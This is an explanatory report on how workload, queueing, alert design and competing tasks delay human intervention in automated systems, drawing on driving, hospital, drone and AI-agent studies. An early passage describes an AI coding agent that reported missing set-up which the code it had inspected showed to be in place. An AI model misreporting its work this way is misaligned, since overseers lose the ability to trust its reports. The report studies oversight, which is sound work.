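# How workload and delegation affect when people intervene in automated monitoring

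## What does it mean to intervene in time, and how is it measured?

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it, receives its warnings and steps in when something goes wrong. Ships, hospitals, railways, aircraft, cars and many AI systems depend on this supervision. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied it as "supervisory control", divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for the next time. Monitoring and intervening are the two done under time pressure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies all five functions to AI agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the record of a 2025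 research seminar, defines that oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk sufficiently.

On a ship's bridge, an officer supervises an autopilot that holds the heading. A current pushes the ship towards shallow water, an alarm sounds, and the officer has to break off a radio call, see what is wrong and change course. On a hospital ward, a monitor sounds an alarm when a child's blood oxygen drops below a limit, but the nurse may be two rooms away with another patient.

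The third case is an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code with little step-by-step direction. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which an agent failed to read a script because it looked in the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Later the agent reported that a piece of set-up was missing, although it had inspected source code that showed the set-up in place. After the failed read, a supervisor has to decide whether to take control, check the agent's later claims more closely, or let it carry on.

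### The steps between a problem and its correction

A person intervenes when they stop, correct or take over what an automated system is doing. This process has seven steps: the problem starts, an alert sounds, and the person notices the alert, turns to it, understands it, decides what to do, and acts. Noticing and turning are separate steps because a nurse, for example, can hear an alarm but finish giving an injection before turning to it.

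Other duties can keep a person from noticing an alert, delay them in turning to it, or interrupt them as they try to understand it. The alert's content also affects how easily they can understand it. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used video filmed in a children's hospital where most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, with the room number and the word "monitor". The message gave no clinical information, so a nurse who read it still had to look at the patient or the screen before starting to judge the problem.

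Trust affects how often a person checks the system before any alert. After an alert, it affects whether the person thinks the alert deserves attention and how much evidence they want before overriding the machine.

Delegation of warnings means giving another person or a machine the first look at alerts, or the choice of which to pass on. It adds a second round of noticing, understanding and deciding before an alert reaches the person who can act. Escalation means passing an alert to a further person because a rule, a timer or a first reviewer requires it. For AI agents, Baum and colleagues propose that the user set the escalation conditions before the agent starts, such as a level of uncertainty above which it must hand the matter back. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour and passes up those that need its owner. If the conditions don't cover a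 problem, no alert reaches the owner and the later steps never begin. A cruder form of delegation is auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking its user to confirm each action.

Intervening does not end the danger at once, so a deadline for intervention has to leave time for the correction to take effect. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 road recordings of drivers taking back control from assistance systems that steer and set the speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 of the events they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

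### Terms for alerts and for people

In a handover, the automation asks the person to take control, while in a takeover the person does so after noticing a problem unprompted. Driving researchers commonly use "takeover" for both, and most of their laboratory results concern handovers. Designers of AI agents make a different distinction. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from taking direct control of the task. It also raises the problem of actions already in progress. A user who stops an agent while it is moving a folder may be left with only some of the files moved.

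An alert is any signal a system uses to draw a person's attention. An alert is a hit if there is a problem and a false alarm if there isn't. A problem without an alert is a miss. These terms describe how accurately the system detects problems, but an accurate alert is not necessarily worth answering. Bonafide and colleagues called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physical state, and actionable if it also led to, or should have led to, treatment or a bedside consultation. Of 194 heart-rate alarms in their intensive care unit, 95.4 per cent were valid and 1.0 per cent were actionable.

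The person's conduct should be graded separately, using four categories: intervening in time, intervening late, never intervening, and intervening needlessly. Intervening late and never intervening can result in the same damage, but they call for different fixes. Someone who intervenes late may need fewer competing duties, while someone who never intervenes may have missed the alert or judged it false. Needless intervention also causes problems. Braking hard for an imagined obstacle endangers the car behind, and a user who halts an agent over every harmless slip gets little work out of it. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because a person who immediately stops everything would score well despite intervening needlessly.

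Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is refraining from checking or acting when it gives none. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, an officer who answers every alarm immediately but also constantly watches the radar shows high compliance and low reliance. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its actual failure rate warrants.

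Trust in automation is a person's expectation that the system will do its job in an uncertain situation. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat it as an attitude, distinct from the trusting behaviour it may lead to. Researchers can only infer trust from questionnaires, bodily signals or behaviour. A slow response is weak evidence of distrust because a nurse, for example, may trust the monitor completely but be unable to leave another patient.

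Review workload is the number of alerts, outputs or requests a person must judge in a given time, and the effort each takes. Utilisation is the share of working time that waiting tasks take up. Forty alerts an hour at one minute each take 40 minutes. If other waiting work takes another 15 minutes, utilisation is 55 minutes out of 60, or about 92 per cent.

### The time budget

The time budget runs from when a problem can be noticed to when harm can no longer be prevented. Intervention time runs from the start of the problem to the person's action, though some studies measure it from the alert instead. In an invented example, a problem starts at second 0, an alert sounds at second 20, and harm becomes unavoidable at second 180. The person is busy with something else until second 95, then needs 40 seconds to understand the problem and 15 to act.

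| Event | As planned | With one more interruption of 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Problem starts | 0 s | 0 s |
| Alert sounds | 20 s | 20 s |
| Person turns to it | 95 s | 130 s |
| Person understands it | 135 s | 170 s |
| Person finishes acting | 150 s | 185 s |
| Harm becomes unavoidable | 180 s | 180 s |

If there is no sign of the problem before the alert, the time budget is 160 seconds. The person uses 130 of them, but spends only 55 dealing with the problem and the other 75 waiting. One more interruption would make the same competent action five seconds too late. A clearer alert that cut the time needed to understand the problem from 40 seconds to 30 would then bring the finish back to second 175, five seconds before the limit.

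*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on automated driving, expresses the time budget as the time the driver needs to take control plus a buffer. In the published cases where both could be calculated, the driver needed 2.65 seconds on average and the suggested buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. Studies often test a budget of 7 seconds, though suggested budgets range from 5 to 15. Drivers respond quickly but clumsily when the budget is very short, and they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

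An alert can be a hit and still leave a driver who waits for it too little time to respond. In the road tests of *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars correctly warned their drivers that they were about to leave the lane, but on average only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. The same article puts the average response time to such a request at about 2.72 seconds.

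### Where the clock starts and stops

Two studies can time the same behavior and report different results because they start or stop the clock at different points. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) starts the clock at the takeover request or the road event that prompts the driver, and stops it at braking, steering or a button press. Liang and colleagues stop it only at the first conscious steering or braking, because drivers can return their hands to the wheel by reflex before they understand the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) records separate times for pressing the button, looking back at the road and consciously taking control, which shows where a delay arose. Bonafide and colleagues stopped the clock when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door,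 so their measure covers turning attention to the patient but excludes any later treatment.

### Why an average misleads

Most response times are usually short, but a few are much longer. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff in Swedish emergency departments took a median of 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity alarm, with the middle half of the times ranging from 15 to 878 seconds. People run out of time in the slow cases, which an average can hide. The 2021 driving study used the average for each experimental condition, which had already obscured the slow drivers, and then dropped the slowest average, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. Dropping it may be sensible for a prediction model, but it removes the case that matters most to a designer choosing a safe time budget.

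Unanswered alerts make intervention time harder to measure because they have no response time to average. Suppose observers follow ten alerts. People answer six of them, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 seconds. One recording stops at 35 seconds with the alert still unanswered, and three alerts remain unanswered when observation ends at 300 seconds. The six response times average about 42 seconds, but that figure leaves out four of the ten alerts and understates how long alerts went unanswered.

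A survival curve keeps them. It plots the share of alerts still unanswered at each moment, and the usual way of drawing it is called the Kaplan–Meier method. At each answer, the analyst divides the number of answers by the number of alerts still under observation and unanswered, and reduces the curve by that fraction. In symbols, with *h* for the fraction at each time, the surviving share is the running product

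S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ).

After the first three answers, 70 per cent of the alerts are still waiting. The alert whose recording stopped at 35 seconds is then removed from the count, but not treated as answered. That leaves six alerts, so the answer at 40 seconds lowers the curve by a sixth, to 58 per cent. The curve drops to 47 per cent at 60 seconds and 35 per cent at 90, then stays flat. The median wait is 60 seconds, and an estimated third or so of alerts remain unanswered through the longest recording.

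The curve also shows how often people would turn to an alert too late for a given time budget. In the worked case, a person who needs 55 seconds to understand and act must turn to the alert by second 125, which is 105 seconds after it sounds. If responses followed this curve, people would miss this deadline for 35 per cent of such alerts, despite the average of 42 seconds.

Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, warn that discarding trials without a response can make the average look too short. They add that keeping those trials requires an assumption that alerts that drop out of observation would have waited no longer or shorter for a response than the alerts that remain. This holds if, for example, a camera breaks at random. It is less certain in Wang and Zhou's study, which estimated how long a dangerous approach took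 to resolve after the driver stepped in. The sensors sometimes lost the car ahead, and that loss may have depended on the traffic, so they present their median of about 2.1 seconds as conditional on the assumption.

Bonafide and colleagues also drew survival curves, but first excluded 108 of 5,070 alarms that came at the end of a recording with the nurse still absent, because they could not determine her response. A survival analysis can include such alarms by counting them as unanswered when the recording ended. They made up only 2.1 per cent of the total, but all came from the much smaller group of alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room, so excluding them may have shortened the measured response times somewhat.

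### What each kind of record can show

In a simulator, the researcher decides when the problem begins, when the alert comes and what else the person has to do, and can repeat the same scene for every participant. This makes simulators the best place to test whether one of these factors causes a delay. The length of the delay applies less well to real settings, because nobody in a simulator can be hurt and participants expect something to happen. Liang and colleagues report that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator times.

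Video captures what people do around an alert, including acts that leave no electronic trace, such as a glance through a window. It also lets reviewers judge afterwards whether the alert warranted a response. Bonafide and colleagues mounted up to six cameras in a room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, all during the day on weekdays. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them. Cost limits how much can be filmed. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* cites an estimate of more than 300 US dollars to record and analyse one hour. Researchers in that study reduced the cost by taking a picture every five seconds, which is often enough to track a nurse walking down a corridor but not to time a driver's foot movement.

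Accident reports are most useful for studying interventions that never came. Investigators can combine recorded data with interviews to reconstruct what the person saw, believed and was busy with over many minutes. But they seldom write reports on cases where an officer on watch had the same distractions and stepped in with seconds to spare, so accident reports cannot be used to calculate how often people intervene too late.

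Usage logs, by contrast, cover large numbers of events from ordinary days (Johansson and colleagues had 396,011 alarms) and time machine events precisely, but they record little about what people did. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, the archive showed whether staff had paused or silenced an alarm or it had ended by itself, but not whether an alarm had ended "by itself" because a nurse had turned up the oxygen or moved the baby. Even a precise timestamp can mark the wrong moment. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 per cent of the events in which drivers braked or steered, the drivers had begun to do so before the log showed the assistance switching off, usually by a fraction of a second.

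Logs of AI agents often record steps, whereas a driving study would measure seconds. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), on programs that operate websites for a user, measures how often users step in, how far through the sequence of actions they do so, and whether they hand control back. These measures are useful for describing habits, but an agent can take ten steps in the time a person needs to read one, so a position in the sequence cannot be compared with a time budget without timestamps. It is also uncertain when a problem starts. In the coding session with the failed read, the trace gave the time of each event, but reviewers had to study the context before they could call the read an error, and a list of an agent's actions does not record where its user was looking.

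## Why does a growing queue of reviews delay each response?

In the invented emergency above, most of the delay was the wait before the person turned to the alert. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate that wait from the number of alerts that arrive in an hour and the number one person could review in an hour of uninterrupted work.

### The simplest queue

Call the arrival rate λ and the review rate μ. Utilisation is λ/μ, and the mean wait before the person starts on an alert is

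W = (λ/μ)/(μ − λ).

If a review takes 2 minutes on average, μ is 30 an hour. With 15 alerts an hour, utilisation is 15/30, or 50 per cent, and the mean wait is 0.5/15 of an hour, or 2 minutes. The table repeats this calculation for higher arrival rates. The share of alerts that wait longer than t is (λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t), and the last column gives this share for 10 minutes.

| Alerts an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Alerts waiting, on average | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
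|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 min | 0.5 | 4% |
| 21 | 70% | 4.7 min | 1.6 | 16% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 min | 3.2 | 29% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 min | 8.1 | 55% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 min | 28 | 82% |

Raising the alert rate from 15 to 24 an hour adds 6 minutes to the mean wait. Going from 24 to 27 adds another 10 minutes, and going from 27 to 29 adds another 40. New alerts keep arriving while the person works through a backlog, so it shrinks only if they have spare capacity, which is the review rate minus the alert rate (μ − λ). At 15 alerts an hour, they can do 15 extra reviews an hour and clear a backlog of ten in 40 minutes on average. At 27 alerts an hour, they can do only three extra reviews, so the same backlog takes 3 hours 20 minutes.

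The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that one person reviews the alerts in order, one at a time, without pausing between them or abandoning any, however long the queue gets. The formula gives a long-run average, which exists only if λ is smaller than μ. Otherwise the queue keeps growing.

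In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) applied this model to a remote pilot who radios air traffic controllers on behalf of a fleet of air taxis. They timed 1,075 calls from an earlier simulator study, in which 12 licensed pilots managed either 4 or 12 aircraft, and then ran 1,000 simulated half-hour missions for each fleet size from 4 to 12. Utilisation rose from 28 per cent with 4 aircraft to 55 per cent with 8 and 80 per cent with 12. The average wait per call rose from 5.8 seconds to 17.5 and then 56.3. Adding the fifth aircraft lengthened the average wait by 2 seconds, and adding the twelfth lengthened it by nearly 17.

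These waits come from the formula, not from measurements in the simulator. The real calls also varied less in length than the formula assumes. It assumes an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, but with 12 aircraft the calls averaged 13.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds. A more general formula multiplies the wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This would reduce the 56-second wait to about 32 seconds.

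In the simulated missions that Saephan and Sadler plotted, those with the lowest utilisation for a given fleet had relatively long maximum queues, because calls came in dense bursts between long idle stretches. A person's average utilisation over a shift can therefore look manageable even if they fell far behind for ten minutes.

### Taking urgent alerts first

In the simple model, all alerts have the same priority. Suppose instead that 3 of the 27 alerts in an hour are urgent, and that after finishing each review, the person takes any urgent alerts first. If ρ is total utilisation and ρ₁ is the part of it due to urgent alerts, the average wait for urgent alerts is (ρ/μ)/(1 − ρ₁). The average wait for the others is that figure divided by (1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.9 and ρ₁ is 0.1, so urgent alerts wait an average of 2 minutes and the others wait 20.

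This is worthwhile because three alerts each wait 16 minutes less, while the other 24 each wait 2 minutes longer. The average wait over all 27 is still 18 minutes, because the person has the same amount of work to do. The benefit shrinks as more alerts are labeled urgent. If 18 of the 27 are urgent, they wait 4.5 minutes and the other nine wait 45.

Sorting the queue also has to rely on information available before the review. An urgent alert with an ordinary label now waits 20 minutes, slightly longer than it would in an unsorted queue.

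Letting urgent alerts interrupt a review would cut their average wait to 13 seconds when three arrive an hour. But that figure assumes a person can stop a review partway through and resume it later without losing time.

### How many systems can one person look after?

Robot researchers approached the same problem by asking how many machines one person can keep working. They call this number fan-out. An early version appears in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, who measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", meaning how long its user can leave it alone. The usual estimate is

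systems per person = (time a system can be left alone / time each visit takes) + 1.

If a system can run alone for 10 minutes and each visit takes 2 minutes, one person can handle an estimated 10/2 + 1, or 6, systems. While one system runs alone, the person has time to visit the other five. The six visits fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so utilisation is 100 per cent. This estimate is a ceiling because it assumes that each system needs attention exactly when the person becomes free.

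Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could manage. The study measured fan-out, the average number of robots active at once. When obstacles covered 35 per cent of the maze, fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for robots that could bounce off, and 5.11 for robots that could plan a way round. When obstacles covered 22 per cent, fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09. An estimate of how many robots of one type a person can manage can therefore be badly wrong for the same robots in a harder environment.

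The researchers could not time a visit directly because much of it takes place in the user's head, so they estimated its length by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. If the equation is right, the result should be the same for every robot type with the same controls. In the first race, the results for the three types were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, which did not differ statistically significantly.

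The equation did less well when the researchers changed the robots' speed. Faster robots ran into trouble sooner, so people kept fewer of them going. Fan-out for the bouncing robots fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at the highest. The calculated effort per visit also fell, from 3.51 to 2.53, although the controls had not changed. Olsen and Wood explain this by dividing a visit into four parts: checking which robot needs help, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. With more robots, the first two parts take longer. A fan-out estimate based on the visit time for a single system will therefore be too high for a group.

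Leaving a robot alone until it got stuck was also a poor way to measure neglect time. On video, users often stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to solve small problems by itself.

### Waiting for someone to notice

The fan-out estimate leaves out all the time a system spends waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting to it. A system may wait in the queue while the person deals with another one, or it may wait because the person has not noticed that it needs help. Their corrected estimate is

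systems per person = time left alone / (visit time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1.

In the example with 10 minutes alone and 2 minutes per visit, adding 1 minute of waiting in the queue and 2 minutes of waiting unnoticed would reduce the estimate from 6 to 10/(2 + 1 + 2) + 1, or 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on a mission to strike air defences. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text, the second showed it as a timeline, and the third also predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds.

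On average, an aircraft waited 35.0 seconds in a queue, 81.5 seconds while the person worked on its problem, and 263.7 seconds when the person had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits in the fan-out calculation for the harder session reduced the estimate by 36 per cent with software that armed and fired automatically, and by up to 67 per cent with other software.

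The simple queue model assumes that no alert waits while the person is free, so the size of the unnoticed wait is a serious problem for it. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only when a problem was present and the person was not doing any other task. Typical cases were an aircraft circling because the person had forgotten to fire, or one flying into a danger zone with nobody redirecting it. They inferred this from mouse clicks and time stamps, so a person who had seen the problem and was still thinking about it would also have counted as unaware. The percentages are rough, with three people per version, but they give a good reason to doubt any staffing plan that counts only the time spent on visits.

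One version of the software, which predicted future busy periods, made matters worse. People who received the predictions became absorbed in smoothing out the schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing at that moment. They had long queues late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan happened at once.

### Fitting the queue to people

In later work, *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) simulated a team of vehicles whose requests queue for one human operator. The vehicles, the operator and the surroundings can all create new tasks, each with its own pattern of arrivals and service times. The simulation also adds a delay for needs the operator hasn't noticed, using a curve that relates the delay to how busy the operator is. To test the simulation, Nehme ran an online experiment in which people searched for objects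 with air and underwater vehicles. Of the participants, 26 had teams with no variety in vehicle type, 25 had medium variety and 23 had high variety.

*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports on 74 participants, the same total as Nehme's three groups, so the two works probably share one set of data. Participants with higher utilisation left vehicles waiting longer through inattention. Including this relationship in the simulation made it match the observed results more closely and improved its predictions for other combinations of vehicles. An alert therefore waits longer when a person is busy, both because it is behind more work and because the person takes longer to notice it. The simple formula includes only the wait behind other work, so it will underestimate the delay at high utilisation.

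In Nehme's simulation, average waits also increased once the variation in service times exceeded 40 per cent, as expected from the (1 + c²)/2 factor. Nehme used the simulation to identify design changes that could cut average waits by 30 per cent, and a further experiment confirmed the predicted benefit of some of them. This supports the simulation more strongly than a close fit to old data would, because the experiment could have shown the predictions to be wrong.

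*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the assumption of random arrivals fails, though it does not fit a queue model. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote control helped one to four automated cars through road works. All the requests arrived together, and participants had 120 seconds to resolve them. Missed requests and the time that cars sat neglected rose with the number of cars, as did average task load, from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Participants missed far more of the four requests when they had to draw each car's path with the mouse than when they could choose among paths the system suggested. Simultaneous requests are plausible in practice, because one set of road works or one software fault can stop many cars at once.

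Switching between tasks also takes time. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, a review of research on people and robot swarms, Hussein and Abbass (2018) link frequent switching to slower responses and more errors. Saephan and Sadler let their simulated pilot move between calls instantly, which they describe as unrealistic. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the time people spent reorienting themselves from the rest of a visit.

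Even a little time spent switching tasks can greatly lengthen waits when utilisation is already high. At 27 alerts an hour, 10 seconds of reorientation lengthens each 2-minute review to 2 minutes 10 seconds and raises utilisation from 90 to 97.5 per cent. The long-run mean wait rises from 18 minutes to about 85. A queue would take far longer than one shift to reach the new average, but it would grow for most of the shift.

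Fatigue would have the same effect if it slowed each review by 10 seconds. The experiments show little about how soon fatigue slows people, because Cummings and Mitchell's sessions lasted half an hour and the pilots' trials were equally short. Motivation matters too. Olsen and Wood switched to races with prizes because some paid volunteers had made little effort, so their results come from people who were trying to win.

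Too little work can also slow people down. Hussein and Abbass report that performance suffers at both very low and very high workload, and Saephan and Sadler cite earlier findings that it deteriorates below 40 per cent utilisation and above 70 per cent. For 2-minute reviews, 70 per cent utilisation means 21 alerts an hour and a mean wait of 4.7 minutes. That is a reasonable starting point for a trial, but it would be a poor fixed rule because, as Saephan and Sadler warn, the best range may depend heavily on the application.

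### When a short queue means hasty review

A person under pressure can also keep the queue down by spending less time on each alert. The pilots' average call fell from 14.6 seconds with 4 aircraft to 13.6 with 12, and their departure requests shortened from 20.1 seconds to 16.8. Some of this may be harmless, such as faster speech. But in 26 calls across the two fleet sizes, the pilot did not read the controller's answer back, a step that lets the controller catch a misheard instruction. Saephan and Sadler excluded those calls from their service times. Wrong callsigns and wrong radio frequencies were common with both fleet sizes. Quality also declined in Colley and colleagues' study, where cars strayed on average about a quarter further from the middle of their lane with four requests than with one.

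Slightly shorter reviews reduce the queue considerably. At 27 alerts an hour, cutting each review from 2 minutes to 1 minute 40 seconds lowers utilisation from 90 to 75 per cent and the mean wait from 18 minutes to 5. A manager who sees only the queue would conclude that the team had caught up. But reviewers might have saved the 20 seconds because the screen layout improved, or because they stopped opening the file that the alert was about.

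Whether shortening reviews does more harm than good depends on how much time there is to act. Suppose a full review recognises 19 of 20 actionable alerts and a shortened one recognises only 16. If harm is hours away, the full review is better. If a review must start within 10 minutes to be useful, full reviews start in time for only about nine of the 20 alerts and catch eight or nine, while shortened reviews start in time for about 17 and catch about 13.

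The recorded waits would be the same whichever deadline applied. Someone has to re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts to find out whether reviewers are missing problems in the faster reviews.

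## Do competing tasks make people step in later?

In the queue model, an alert waits because the person is reviewing another one. A driver who reads on a phone while the car steers itself has no queue, but may still respond late because they are looking at the phone and holding it. Experiments confirm that competing tasks delay intervention. When an alert prompts the person to step in, these tasks usually add an average delay of between a fraction of a second and about a second and a half. Without an alert, the person can fail to step in before the harm is done.

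### Eyes, hands and mind

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The cars steered and set their own speed while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel. As in the 2021 driving study, take-over time ran from the take-over request or road event until the driver acted. Of the 520 average times from the studies, 486 came from conditions with a request, so the results mostly describe requested handovers.

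The table shows two estimates of the delay that another task adds. One comes from comparing conditions within the same experiment. The other comes from a statistical model of all 520 averages, which adjusts for urgency, the type of alert and other differences between studies.

| What the other task occupied | Added time within experiments | Added time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, holding a device | 1.33 s | 0.56 s |
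| Eyes, with no device in the hands | 0.29 s | 0.20 s |
| Ears or working memory | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The model's figures are for an urgent situation with an audible request, in which a driver with a visual task takes 2.15 seconds on average to step in. Holding a device increases that time by about 26 per cent. When urgency is low, the time without a device in hand is 3.43 seconds, so the same percentage adds 0.89 seconds. This may explain part of the gap between the two estimates for handheld devices.

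Unadjusted comparisons between studies can mislead. Within experiments, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster, but across studies, conditions with a request had a longer average time than those without (2.75 seconds against 2.40). Studies without requests more often used partial automation, in which drivers must watch the road, and less often gave drivers something else to do.

The delay for handheld devices seems to come from having to put the device down. Tasks that involved hand movements, such as tapping a screen, had no significant effect of their own in the model. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), found that tasks combining visual and mental demands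 lengthened intervention time, and that those also using the hands lengthened it more. The two results are compatible if many of the tasks that also used the hands involved holding something.

Visual tasks add so little time partly because most requests include a sound, which drivers can hear while looking elsewhere. In a handful of experiments, drivers responded to a sound or vibration 1.41 seconds sooner than to a purely visual request. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites research in which drivers who were reading glanced at the road less often and responded more slowly and less steadily than drivers with a listening task.

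Mental load may impair driving after the driver has responded. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) cites a finding that the mental load of another task worsened drivers' control of steering and speed as they took over, whereas its visual and physical demands had no significant effect. A driver who is deep in thought may therefore take the wheel as quickly as anyone else but steer badly, a problem that intervention time alone would not reveal.

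### The Tempe crash

The drivers in these experiments usually had an alert to bring their attention back. The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had no useful alert on the night of 18 March 2018, when the car, which was driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

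According to the Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

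The alert in the Tempe crash came too late for anyone to use, since even the fastest average response time in the data that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. To prevent the crash, the operator would have had to notice the danger on her own. Her phone was in the console, so she was looking at it but not holding it. In the experiments, that kind of task added only 0.29 seconds to response times. But the request to take over usually ended the distraction in those experiments, whereas the operator in Tempe stayed distracted until she happened to look up.

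The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Some months earlier, the company had cut its crews from two people to one, so nobody else was in the car to notice the danger.

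### Watching several robots

An experiment with simulated robots shows the effect of an alert more directly. In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 21 people, mostly students, who watched either three or six robots move around a map. In half the sessions, a warning icon appeared in a list beside the map whenever a robot left its planned path. In the other half, participants had to spot the deviation on the map. Each person completed all four combinations of robot number and alert condition, for two and a half minutes each.

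A robot left its path every 5 seconds, whether there were three robots or six. If the participant did not redirect it within 6 seconds, it either stopped or returned to its path by itself. People with six robots therefore had more places to look but no more problems to fix, so if they stepped in later, it was probably because they noticed the problems later.

| Comparison | Difference in average reaction time |
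|---|---|
| Six robots instead of three, with warnings | 0.18 s slower (not statistically significant) |
| Six robots instead of three, without warnings | 1.24 s slower |
| No warnings instead of warnings, three robots | 1.05 s slower |
| No warnings instead of warnings, six robots | 2.11 s slower |

Doubling the number of robots from three to six measurably slowed people only when they had no warnings. The number of robots they let come to a stop followed the same pattern. With six robots and no warnings, the median was two. With warnings, it was zero for both three and six robots.

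The measured differences in reaction time may be smaller than the real ones. If a robot returned to its path before the participant responded, that deviation had no reaction time. With six robots and no warnings, the median share of deviations that ended this way was 18 per cent, compared with zero in the other three conditions. The average reaction time for the hardest condition therefore leaves out some of the slowest responses.

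Warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to redirect robots, and Bahodi and colleagues report that people lost their overview of the other robots. This did no harm in the experiment because a warning accompanied every deviation. If a warning system missed some problems, a person who had stopped scanning the map would probably notice them later than someone who had never had warnings.

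A person who has noticed an alert still has to work out what is happening. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone, one vehicle at a time. A sound announced each hazard, and up to three other vehicles then closed in from different directions. Participants reported how many vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order. They got this information from camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the hazard, or both.

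Participants rated their own awareness of the situation lower for the drone than for the car. With camera views alone, the average awareness score was 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and the average workload rating was 4.7 for the car and 5.4 for the drone. The vest raised awareness scores but did not significantly change workload ratings. The drone scenario had 14 possible hazard positions on three levels, while the car scenario had eight on one level, and the vest's signals for the drone were also more complicated. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of vehicle type from the effect of display difficulty.

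The study by Wang and colleagues also provides little evidence about delay. Participants pressed a key when they were ready to report, but they had no time limit, and the researchers analysed their self-ratings of awareness, not the key presses. Those ratings are a doubtful substitute for either speed or accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this questionnaire tracked people's confidence, while a test that stopped the task to ask questions measured what they knew.

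### Noticing a problem but waiting to act

A person can notice a problem immediately but step in late because they are still deciding what to do. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers given a long time to take over took 1.35 seconds longer to do so than drivers given a short time. They explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

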